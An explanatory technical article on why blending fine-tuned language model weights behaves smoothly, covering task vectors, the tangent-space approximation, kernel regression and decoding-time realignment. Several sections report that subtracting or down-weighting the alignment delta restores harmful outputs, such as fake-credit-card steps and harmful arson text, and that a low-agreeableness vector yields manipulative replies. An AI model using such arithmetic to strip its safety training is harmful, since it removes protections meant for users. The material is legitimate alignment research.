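# Linearized fine-tuning and the tangent-space explanation of smooth weight interpolation

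## What does it mean for fine-tuning to be linear?

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, such as answering politely or refusing dangerous requests. The fine-tuned model normally keeps the original's architecture, so the two lists of weights match entry by entry and can be averaged, which is the same as adding half their difference to the original weights.

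Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from a common starting point usually gives a model that still produces sensible outputs, and behaviour often shifts gradually between the two. This is surprising because a deep network is a very nonlinear function of its weights, so the average of two good settings could easily produce nonsense. The tangent-space explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network's outputs change almost in proportion to the move, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Merging models this way is already widespread. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, estimated that merging had produced roughly 30% of the models on one public leaderboard of open language models.

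### Task vectors and a dial for behaviour

The base weights, written θ0, are the weights from which fine-tuning starts, whether pretrained or already instruction-tuned. Subtracting them from the fine-tuned weights gives the task vector τ, a term that comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. When the fine-tuning is alignment training, τ is also called the alignment delta. A blended model has the weights

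θ0 + ατ

where α is the mixing coefficient. Setting α to 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Values in between interpolate, values above 1 extrapolate, and negative values subtract the task vector, which people do to weaken a behaviour: fine-tune a model on toxic text, subtract its task vector from the base weights, and the output becomes less toxic.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, scaled task vectors in this way to control personality. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on dialogues showing a high or a low level of one of five traits, and added each task vector back at 20 strengths α between 0.1 and 2. A GPT model scored the resulting models' interview answers on a five-point scale. Across the two agreeableness vectors, the scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, and their correlation with α was above 0.9. The low-agreeableness model's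 output expressed interest only in people who could help it reach its goal at α = 1, and described the reader as a pawn at α = 2.

Scaling the vectors by negative coefficients worked less well. Subtracting the high-agreeableness vector lowered the score from 4.24 to 2.60, as intended. Subtracting the low-agreeableness vector should have raised it. The paper's text describes an increase, but its table shows a drop to 3.60. The table shows the same reversal for the other four traits, though only barely for extraversion. Some answers contained disclaimers about having no feelings, and Sun and colleagues suspect that subtraction removes general conversational ability along with the trait.

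A personality score is also several steps removed from logits, which are what the tangent-space explanation is about. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a token or class before scores are turned into probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the second word's logit minus the first's rises linearly from −4 to 4 as α goes from 0 to 1. The probability of the second word still follows an S-shaped curve, with values of about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

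So the shape of a behavioural curve is weak evidence either way. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, blended pairs of Llama-2-7B models they had fine-tuned to opposite extremes of a style. Politeness, formality and simplicity scores rose roughly linearly between the two extremes, while sentiment and humour scores rose smoothly but flattened near one or both ends. The scores were a classifier's probabilities for the generated text, so we can't tell from either shape how the logits moved. With the two fine-tuned models at α = 0 and α = 1, extrapolation stayed predictable until α fell below about −1 or rose above about 2, where the scores became erratic and the text degraded.

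### The first-order expansion

The explanation itself is one line of calculus:

f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + J(x)τ

Here x is an input, such as a prompt, and f(x; θ) is the list of logits that the network with weights θ computes for it. J(x) is the Jacobian of f with respect to the weights, taken at θ0. It has one row per logit and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes as that weight changes. For each logit, J(x)τ multiplies every weight's change by its rate and adds up the results.

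The right-hand side is the linearized model. If it describes the real network well throughout fine-tuning, then fine-tuning is in the tangent regime, also called the kernel, lazy or linear regime. In the linearized model, adding ατ to the pretrained weights changes the logits by αJ(x)τ, so half the task vector produces half the change, a negative coefficient reverses it, and the effects of two task vectors add. The model is linear in its weights, but Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) stress in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that such a model is usually not linear in its inputs. A linearized language model would therefore still depend on its prompt in a complicated way.

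A network with two weights can show the approximation both succeeding and failing. Let f = a·b·x, with base weights a = b = 1 and input x = 1, so the output is 1. The derivatives with respect to a and b are b·x = 1 and a·x = 1, respectively.

| Change in each weight | Real output | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.20 |
| 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

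The linear prediction leaves out the product of the two changes, which is 0.01 in the first row and 1 in the second. In both cases, the output changes smoothly with α. With a task vector of (1, 1), the output is (1 + α)², which rises smoothly from 1 to 4, yet the linearized model is off by a quarter at α = 1. Smooth blending alone therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning is in the tangent regime.

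Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, make a first-order argument specifically for alignment training. Alignment methods typically include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from a reference model's, and they reason that this keeps the weight change small. They expand a single overall alignment score rather than the logits, so their argument requires weaker assumptions than the tangent regime does.

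Researchers use the linearized model in two ways. In post-hoc linearization, they fine-tune the real network, put the resulting task vector into the linearized model, and check whether it performs as well as the fine-tuned network. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) uses this method to test whether fine-tuning was linear. In linear fine-tuning, researchers train the linearized model itself, which optimizes the task vector for that model.

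### Why training a linearized model is kernel regression

Kernel methods predict the output for a new input by comparing it with the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures similarity by the output gradients that two inputs produce at the base weights. For a single logit it is their inner product:

K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ

Two inputs count as similar if the same small weight changes would move the outputs for both.

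Now train the linearized model on inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets y₁, …, yₙ. The squared loss is

L(τ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ0) + J(xᵢ)τ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀrᵢ, where rᵢ is the current error on example i. Gradient descent starts at τ = 0 and only ever adds multiples of the vectors J(xᵢ)ᵀ. The task vector must therefore have the form τ = Σᵢ cᵢJ(xᵢ)ᵀ, with one number cᵢ for each training example. Substituting this into the linearized model gives

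f_lin(x) = f(x; θ0) + Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ)

The individual weights no longer appear. If training runs until the model fits every target, and the matrix K of similarities between training inputs is invertible, the coefficients are c = K⁻¹(y − f₀), where y lists the targets and f₀ lists the base model's outputs on the training inputs. Fine-tuning is then kernel regression on the base model's errors.

In the two-weight network, J(x) = (x, x), so K(x, x′) = 2xx′. If the only training example is x = 1 with target 1.2, the base model's error is 0.2, which gives c = 0.2/2 = 0.1 and a task vector of (0.1, 0.1). For the new input x = 3, kernel regression predicts 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.6, and the real network with the task vector added to its weights returns 3.63. If the training target is 3 instead, the task vector becomes (1, 1). The linearized model still fits the target exactly, but the real network returns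 4 at x = 1.

The idea comes from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), which proved that the kernel of a network with random starting weights stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. This result does not automatically apply to a pretrained model, which has finite width. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) also points out that fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and often uses Adam, an optimizer that the standard kernel formula does not describe.

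Malladi and colleagues define kernel behaviour in this setting by two conditions. A first-order expansion must describe each training step well, and the gradients must stay close to their values before training. The second condition is harder to meet, because almost any network is nearly linear over a small enough step. When the two weights go from 1 to 2, the gradient doubles and the kernel grows from 2xx′ to 8xx′. The kernel computed at the base weights is then badly out of date by the end of training, even if each step was small.

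### Five claims that share one word

Papers on weight blending use "linear" for at least five different claims.

| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| Output linearity | The logits change in proportion to the weight change, as the first-order expansion predicts |
| Feature linearity | At every layer, the internal features of a blended model approximately equal the same blend of the two models' features |
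| Linear mode connectivity | The loss stays low along the straight line between two models |
| Straight training path | The weights move in a nearly straight line as training proceeds |
| Weight disentanglement | Each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs |

Only output linearity is the tangent-space explanation. Small examples show that each of the other four claims is different from it.

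Feature linearity comes closest. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) blended the weights of pairs of models fine-tuned on different tasks from one pretrained checkpoint, then compared the blended model's features with the blend of the two models' features. In the later layers of image and text networks, the two had nearly the same direction and length. They conjecture that such networks act roughly as linear maps from weights to features. However, the line between two fine-tuned models need not pass through the base weights, so features can blend linearly along it even if the expansion at the base weights is inaccurate. In the two-weight network, suppose a·x is the internal feature and the fine-tuned models are (1, 2) and (2, 2). Both the feature and the output blend exactly, because only a differs between the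 models. But at x = 1, the expansion at the base weights (1, 1) predicts 3 for the second model, whose output is 4.

Linear mode connectivity concerns the loss, a single number averaged over a dataset. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measures it by the error barrier, the highest error along the line between two networks minus the average error at its ends, and counts a barrier below 2% as stable. Suppose the two-weight network only has to give a positive output for x = 1. Every blend between (1, 1) and (2, 2) is then correct and the barrier is zero, although the output follows a curve. If outputs are exactly linear in the weights, then for the usual convex losses, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the loss between two models never rises above the straight line joining their losses. Output linearity therefore predicts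 a low barrier, but many networks with curved outputs would have one too.

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar one-way result for a weaker form of feature linearity, in which the blended model's features need only point in the same direction as the blend of the two models' features. If two classifiers satisfy this condition and each has an error rate of at most ε, any blend of them has an error rate of at most 2ε.

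The weights can follow a straight path during training even when the output is not linear in them. If the two-weight network is trained from (1, 1) towards an output of 4 at x = 1, the two gradients are always equal, so the weights move in a straight line to (2, 2), while the output grows as the square of their shared value. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, report nearly straight weight paths in reinforcement learning and rule out small updates as the main cause. A perfectly linearized model can also take a curved path. In the closed-form solution that Lee and colleagues give for squared loss, different components of the error shrink at different speeds, which can bend the path.

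Weight disentanglement is about interference between tasks, and it does not require the output to be linear in the weights. Suppose a network returns a² on one task's inputs and b² on another's, where a and b are weights. Changing b never affects the first task, even though neither output is linear in the weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that their general definition does not require each task's part of the function to be linear. Output linearity does not guarantee disentanglement either. In a linearized model, adding the second task vector τ₂ changes the output on a first-task input x by exactly J(x)τ₂, which need not be zero.

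## What happens along the straight line between two models?

Suppose someone averages the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version, and the new model's logits lie almost exactly halfway between those of the two. A short calculation shows that this is weak evidence that fine-tuning stayed in the tangent regime. Even if the logits change perfectly linearly between the two models, the model's answer can switch abruptly.

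### Curvature and the interpolation gap

Take one input and follow one of its logits as α changes. Let f(α) be that logit in the model with weights θ0 + ατ, and keep one more term of the Taylor expansion than the linearized model does:

f(α) = f0 + αg + ½α²h

Here f0 is the base model's logit. The slope g is the entry of J(x)τ for that logit, and the curvature h is the rate at which the slope changes along the line. The linearized model keeps only f0 + αg. At α = 1 it predicts f0 + g, while the real fine-tuned model gives f0 + g + h/2, so the linearized prediction is off by h/2.

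Blending experiments usually measure something else, the interpolation gap: the logit of the model with blended weights minus the same blend of the two models' logits. Substituting the quadratic gives

f(α) − [(1 − α)f(0) + αf(1)] = −½α(1 − α)h

The gap does not depend on the slope. At the midpoint it is h/8 in size, a quarter of the tangent error at α = 1. Outside the interval it grows quickly, and at α = 2 it equals h. The table gives the values for f0 = 0, g = 4 and h = −1.

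| α | Real logit | Blend of the two models' logits | Interpolation gap | Tangent prediction | Tangent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.5 | −3.5 | −1 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.875 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 2 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | −6 | 16 | −8 |

Between the two models, the logit changes by 3.5 and stays within 0.125 of the straight line joining its endpoint values, so it would look straight on a plot. However, the tangent prediction for the fine-tuned model is 4 instead of 3.5, which overstates the change by a seventh. The real logit peaks at α = 4 and falls beyond that, while the linearized model still predicts a rise.

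Smooth interpolation is weak evidence for the tangent regime because it uses the fine-tuned model's own logit as one of its two fixed points, and that logit already includes the effect of the curvature. Extrapolation, including subtraction, is a harder test because it has no fixed point beyond the model being tested.

The same formula holds between any two models, with the difference of their weights in place of τ. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found erratic scores at α below about −1 and above about 2, where the quadratic gap is more than about eight times its midpoint size. Curvature may be the cause, though text can degrade for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues compared features at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, all between the two models, where curvature is hardest to see.

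### When the curvature itself changes

In a real network h need not be constant along the line. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, derived an exact formula for this case while studying averages of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. If h(t) is the curvature at position t on the line, then

gap = −∫ w(t)h(t) dt, from t = 0 to 1

where w(t) is (1 − α)t up to t = α and α(1 − t) after it. These weights form a tent with its peak at α, and they fall to zero at both models. The area under the tent is α(1 − α)/2, so a constant curvature gives back the earlier formula.

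Taylor's theorem gives a similar formula for the tangent error at α = 1, but with curvature weighted by 1 − t, which is largest at the base model. Curvature near the base model therefore adds almost nothing to the interpolation gap, although it has the most weight in the tangent error.

An extreme example is f(α) = α + 0.05(1 − e^(−20α)), which bends sharply just after leaving the base weights and is nearly straight from then on. Its slope at the base is 2, so the linearized model predicts a logit of 2 for the fine-tuned model, but the actual value is 1.05. The interpolation gap never exceeds about 0.04 between the two models. The rule that the midpoint gap is a quarter of the tangent error therefore holds only in the quadratic case, and a small measured gap does not bound the tangent error.

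A cubic term can also hide curvature from a test at a single point. Adding α³/3 to the example in the table makes the midpoint gap exactly zero but changes the gap at α = 2 from −1 to +1. An experimenter who measured only the midpoint would see no deviation from linearity and could not predict the sign of the extrapolation error. The error in Wortsman and colleagues' quadratic approximation depends on the third derivative along the line, so the approximation works when the curvature changes little between the two models. This depends partly on how far the weights move, and a later section covers the bounds.

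Wortsman and colleagues then asked what the gap does to the loss. They compared the cross-entropy loss of a model with blended weights with the loss from blending the two models' logits. Leaving out a constant that rescales the logits, their approximation is

loss with blended weights − loss with blended logits ≈ ½α(1 − α)(V − C)

C is the second derivative of the blended model's loss along the line. V is the average over inputs of the variance in the difference between the two models' logits, with classes drawn from the blended model's predictions. If the logits are exactly linear, C equals V and the two sides of the comparison have the same loss. The loss still curves upward in that case, so curvature in the logits appears only as a difference between C and V.

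Wortsman and colleagues checked the approximation on CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text, after fine-tuning it on the image dataset ImageNet at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. When they excluded the highest rate, the approximation correlated strongly with the true difference in loss and usually had the right sign. They did not expect it to be tight at 10⁻⁴, because fine-tuning at that rate moves the weights far from their starting point.

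Accuracy is a poorer guide than loss to whether the logits change linearly along the line. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 small image classifiers from different random starting weights, paired them, and reordered the neurons in one model of each pair to match the other. Near either model, mixing the weights and mixing the logits gave similar accuracy curves, but the logits moved in clearly different directions. They measured the angle between the change in logits from weight mixing and the straight path to the other model's logits. Close to the first model the angle was large, whereas it would be zero if the logits changed linearly.

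In the notation above, the direction of change near the first model is the tangent direction g. A large angle there means the tangent points away from the second model's logits. These networks did not come from a shared base model, so there is no reason to expect the tangent explanation to hold for them. Its failure is not visible in their accuracy curves near the endpoints.

### From logits to behaviour

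Now suppose the logits really are exactly linear in α. A language model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. If p₀(v) and p₁(v) are the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models give to token v, the blended model gives

p(v) ∝ p₀(v)^(1−α) · p₁(v)^α

This is a normalized geometric mixture, which raises the two models' probabilities for each option to powers, multiplies them, and rescales the results to sum to one. With two options, the rescaling cancels out of the log-odds, the difference between the two logits, so the log-odds move in a straight line. The probability then follows the S-curve from the previous section. The table shows that curve beside a steeper one with log-odds from −20 to 20.

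| α | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds, wider range | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | −20 | almost 0 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 11.9% | −10 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 88.1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 20 | almost 100% |

In the first example, about four fifths of the change happens in the middle half of the line. In the second, the probability rises from 12% to 88% as α moves from 0.45 to 0.55. A plot of refusals against α would be almost flat, then jump, then be almost flat again, even though the underlying logits are linear in α. A sudden change in behaviour therefore need not mean that the network is nonlinear. One can check by converting the probabilities to log-odds and seeing whether those lie on a line.

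Greedy decoding turns the S-curve into a step because it always picks the most probable token. But each prompt can have its own crossing point, so a refusal rate averaged over a thousand prompts can rise gradually even if the model switches abruptly from answering to refusing on each one.

With three or more options, linear logits can make a behaviour more likely partway along the line than at either end. Suppose the base model complies with a request 60% of the time, hedges 39% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, while the fine-tuned model complies 1% of the time, hedges 39% and refuses 60%. At α = 0.5, the geometric mixture gives the hedged answer a probability of about 72%, because it is the only option with a substantial probability under both models.

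Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) report a real case like this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They mixed the logits of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from before and after preference training, and asked the mixed model how to make a fake credit card. With no weight on the aligned model, the output was a set of steps. With a weight of one sixth, the output was a condemnation of criminal activity followed by a general overview. The aligned model alone produced advice against the whole idea, and at a weight of 10 the warning began to lose coherence.

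### What mixing does to the KL penalty

For models aligned with a KL penalty, this kind of mixing has a precise meaning. Let π be a policy, the rule that gives each whole response y to a prompt x its probability. Training looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

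π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. To see why, replace the reward in the objective with β times (log π* − log π_ref + log Z). The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

Now mix the log-probabilities of whole responses. To keep the two operations apart, let λ be the coefficient for mixing outputs, while α remains the coefficient for mixing weights:

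(1 − λ) log π_ref + λ log π* = log π_ref + (λ/β)r − λ log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so rescaling the probabilities removes it and leaves the optimal policy for a penalty of β/λ. Liu and colleagues proved this and based their method, decoding-time realignment, on it. If training used β = 0.1, mixing at λ = 0.5 gives the policy that training with β = 0.2 would ideally have produced, and λ = 2 corresponds to β = 0.05.

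Extrapolation can therefore be interpreted here as training with a weaker penalty. It carries the same risk, which is that the model may get a high reward while losing the quality that the reward was supposed to measure.

Mixing two aligned policies works in the same way. If π₁ and π₂ are optimal for rewards r₁ and r₂, with the same reference model and the same β, then

w log π₁ + (1 − w) log π₂ = log π_ref + [w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂]/β + constant

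The mixture is optimal for the weighted sum of the two rewards. Each reward is divided by the β of its own training run, so if the penalties differed, an equal mix gives more influence to the reward trained with the weaker one. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the two-reward result to let users set their own trade-off between, for example, helpfulness and harmlessness, and extends it to a family of penalties other than KL.

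If fine-tuning were in the tangent regime, blending the models' weights would blend their logits, and scaling the alignment delta by α would approximate retraining with a KL penalty of β/α. This interpretation of the mixing coefficient is attractive, but it depends on several approximations.

The first is that training reaches the optimum. Shi and colleagues bound the shortfall when it does not. Suppose each trained policy's log-probability for any response is within L of the optimal policy's, and the KL divergence from the reference model to either policy is at most C. The mixture then falls short of the best achievable objective by at most 2e^C·L. L is the worst case over all complete responses, and log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the bound may be loose for long answers.

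### Token by token, then weight by weight

The derivation above mixes probabilities of whole responses. Computing that mixture exactly would require summing over every possible response, so in practice researchers mix the two models' logits at each token and sample from the result. This rescales the probabilities at every token, by a constant that depends on the text so far.

A small example shows the difference. Every response starts with A or B, and both models give each a probability of 50%. B ends the response, while A is followed by either "yes" or "no". The reference model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, and the aligned model gives them 10% and 90%. At λ = 0.5, the whole-response mixture gives relative weights of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 to "A yes", 0.15 to "A no" and 0.5 to B, so B has a probability of 62.5% after rescaling. Token-by-token mixing gives B a probability of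 only 50%, because both models give the first token the same probabilities.

The exact mixture lowers the probability of A because the two models disagree about what follows it. Token-by-token mixing rescales the probabilities after A, so this disagreement doesn't affect the probability of A. At λ = 2, the error is much larger and has the opposite sign, since the exact mixture gives B a probability of only 11%, while token-by-token mixing still gives it 50%. Extrapolation can therefore be a harder test than interpolation, even when the logits are exactly linear.

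Correcting the error requires information about later tokens. A theorem in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) shows that the optimal choice of the next token combines the frozen model's logits with a value function, which measures how well each continuation is expected to turn out. *Collab* (2025) notes that the exact function is unavailable in practice, so decoding methods have to estimate it.

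Blending weights adds another approximation, because a model with weights θ0 + ατ produces the mixed logits only if the interpolation gap is zero. Shi and colleagues point out that the gap is exactly zero when the two models differ only in their last layer and that layer is a linear projection. In the two-weight network f = a·b·x, this corresponds to changing only b. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Rewarded soups* that blending weights approximates blending outputs when the fine-tuned weights stay close together.

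There is no guarantee beyond such cases. Shi and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, there are networks and rewards for which no blend of the trained weights is optimal for the weighted reward. They also give a simple example in which weight averaging fails. An attention layer depends on the product of two matrices, so flipping the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the flipped layer with the original sets both matrices to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to flip the signs like this, and the theorem only shows that failures exist, so we can't infer from either result how far blended weights fall short of the optimum in typical aligned models.

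### Experiments that mix logits directly

Liu and colleagues tested their method by comparing the mixed models with models retrained at the penalties that mixing was supposed to imitate. The simplest test used a small summarization model, a penalty of β = 0.1, and a reward that depended only on whether the summary's length fell within a set range. As λ varied, the mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths.

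The next experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences and λ between 0.5 and 10. PaLM 2, a large language model from Google, compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates even when λ was far above 1. Both improved on the original aligned model at some values of λ above 1, which suggests that the original model's penalty had been too strong.

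A second measure was less favourable. Liu and colleagues checked how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. The mixed and retrained models agreed closely at small λ but less as λ rose, a difference that was mostly not visible in the judged win rates. Liu and colleagues attribute the growing disagreement to the approximation failing in extrapolation.

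Mixing two models' logits roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to reproduce the mixed distribution. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, instead put the alignment into one extra layer. They copied a model's first layer, initialized the copy to have no effect, inserted it before the original layers, and ran preference training on the new layer alone. To generate text, the model processes the input both with and without the trained layer and mixes the two sets of logits with a coefficient λ.

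They applied this to four open models and evaluated them at five values of λ, using greedy decoding. The table gives win rates in percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with another language model judging the answers. The last two columns give the win rates predicted at λ = 0.5 and λ = 2 by a straight line through the results at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

| Model | λ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Line at 0.5 | Line at 2 |
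|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.0 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 17.3 | 21.8 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 34.3 | 14.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 26.7 | 81.9 |

At λ = 0.5, the straight line predicts the win rate to within 4 points for every model. At λ = 2, it works for the smaller Llama model but misses by 11 to 32 points for the other three. Zhu and colleagues mixed the next-token logits linearly, so for any given preceding text the logits are exactly linear in λ. The flattening must therefore arise between the logits and the win rate. The same pattern in a weight-blending experiment would not, on its own, show that the network's logits are nonlinear in λ.

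Other measures did not rise consistently with λ. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score for the second turn of a conversation rose from 7.01 to 7.53 at λ = 0.5, then fell to 5.58 at λ = 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. When they trained a Qwen 7B model for a second supervised epoch on multi-turn dialogue before the preference training, the score at λ = 2 was 7.06. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell steadily with λ for Qwen2.5-7B, from 82% to 66%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 57% to 61% at λ = 1, then fell to 55% at λ = 2.

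In another experiment, a small Qwen chat model was trained by reinforcement learning on 32 competition problems and tested on the same 32. Accuracy was 37.5% for the original model (λ = 0), 53.1% for the equal mixture (λ = 0.5) and 46.9% for the trained model (λ = 1). The mixture did better than both, but it solved only two more problems than the trained model.

None of these results test the tangent regime, because the researchers imposed linearity on the outputs instead of finding it in the weights. But the results do provide a baseline for measuring the interpolation gap, since mixed logits can be compared with blended weights for the same two models and coefficients. Liu and colleagues made this comparison on Zephyr-7B and found that blending weights was feasible but scored worse than mixing logits on a chat benchmark. Shi and colleagues found that mixing logits earned 12.8% more reward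 overall than merging weights when they gave three objectives equal importance.

Shi and colleagues' clearest contrast between mixing logits and blending weights came from extrapolation. They combined a model trained for helpfulness and one trained for safety, with coefficients of 5 and −4, and asked a question about arson. Mixing the logits produced fluent, harmful text, while blending the weights produced the word "Start" over and over. Under the quadratic approximation, the interpolation gap at those coefficients is 80 times its size at the midpoint. The approximation is unreliable that far out, but the coefficients alone can't explain the repetition, because mixing the logits with the same coefficients produced fluent text.

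## Does fine-tuning a language model behave like kernel regression?

If fine-tuning stays in the tangent regime, it amounts to kernel regression with the NTK. Earlier work on image recognition had found kernel regression within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues then ran the first systematic test on language models and found kernel behaviour on 8 of 14 classification tasks, by fairly lenient criteria. Since 2025, other researchers have taken related measurements on generative models, and their results depend heavily on the kind of training.

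### From one training step to a kernel

Malladi and colleagues call their two conditions for kernel behaviour linearization (the first-order expansion describes each step well) and fixed features (the gradients stay close to their starting values). Suppose one step of gradient descent uses the training example x′ and a learning rate η. Let χ be the output derivative, the rate at which the loss changes as the logit changes. The step moves the weights by −ηχ∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) is the logit's gradient with respect to the weights. For any other input x, the two conditions together give

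change in f(x) ≈ −ηχK(x, x′)

where K is the NTK at the base weights.

This formula doesn't cover Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Early in training, with a small learning rate, the gradient hardly changes from step to step, so the ratio is close to +1 or −1 and every weight moves by about the same amount. Malladi and colleagues therefore derived a kernel for updates that use only the gradient's sign:

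K_sign(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))

In the two-weight network f = a·b·x with a = b = 1, the ordinary kernel between a new input x = 1 and a training input x′ is 2x′, so a training input of 3 has thirty times the influence of one of 0.1. The sign kernel is 2 for both training inputs.

The sign kernel is not symmetric, which makes the regression harder to solve, so Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that takes signs on both sides. On TREC, a question-classification task, the symmetric version scored 58% with 16 examples per class, while the asymmetric version, which is the theoretically correct one, scored under 23%. They suspect the solver caused the low score. Fine-tuning with sign updates did about as well as Adam on most tasks, which supports the sign approximation. But the approximation covers only early training, and a concurrent analysis by Littwin and Yang found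 that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

### Why a prompt should help

RoBERTa-base, the model in these experiments, has 125 million weights and was pretrained to fill in missing words. A prompt turns classification into the same kind of problem. To classify a film review, one appends "It was" and a blank, then compares the model's logits for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The usual alternative is to put a new classifier on top of the model.

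Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if the output derivative on every example shrinks to zero as the pretrained model gets wider, which means that an infinitely wide model would already solve the task when prompted. They prove that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task shows linearization and fixed features in the limit of infinite width.

The two-weight network shows why. One step of gradient descent on x = 1 from a = b = 1 changes each weight by −ηχ, so the output changes by

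−2ηχ + η²χ²

The first term is the linear prediction and the second is its error. If χ is ten times smaller, the first term is ten times smaller and the second is a hundred times smaller. A model that nearly solves the task therefore needs only a small correction, whose nonlinear part is negligible. This doesn't apply to a randomly initialized classifier, because its initial predictions are no better than chance, however wide the model beneath it is.

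For Adam, the theorem also assumes that the learning rate shrinks along with χ. Sign updates ignore the size of χ, so without this assumption the steps would stay full-sized even when the model is nearly correct. Malladi and colleagues note that the best learning rates are smaller for fine-tuning than for pretraining, which fits the assumption, but the theorem still partly assumes the small steps that the argument requires.

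They also made a rough check of whether the tasks are natural by comparing the average size of χ in RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large before any fine-tuning. The average was smaller in the larger model on four of nine tasks, the same on two and larger on three. Its values in the larger model ranged from 0.25 to 0.52, far from zero. These results provide little support for the assumption, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width because RoBERTa-large is also deeper.

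*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves a related result for networks that include transformer decoders, the architecture behind most generative language models. If the network is wide enough, the NTK stays stable during training that starts from pretrained weights. Neither theorem shows whether any particular model is wide enough.

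### Kernel regression against fine-tuning

The 14 tasks included sentiment analysis, topic classification, paraphrase detection and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each task, Malladi and colleagues drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They also ran a smaller set of experiments with 512 per class. The table compares kernel regression with prompt-based fine-tuning by gradient descent. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for MRPC, which is scored by F1.

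| Task | Kernel, 16 | Fine-tuned, 16 | Kernel, 64 | Fine-tuned, 64 | Kernel, 512 | Fine-tuned, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 88.3 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 73.4 | 73.9 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 89.2 |
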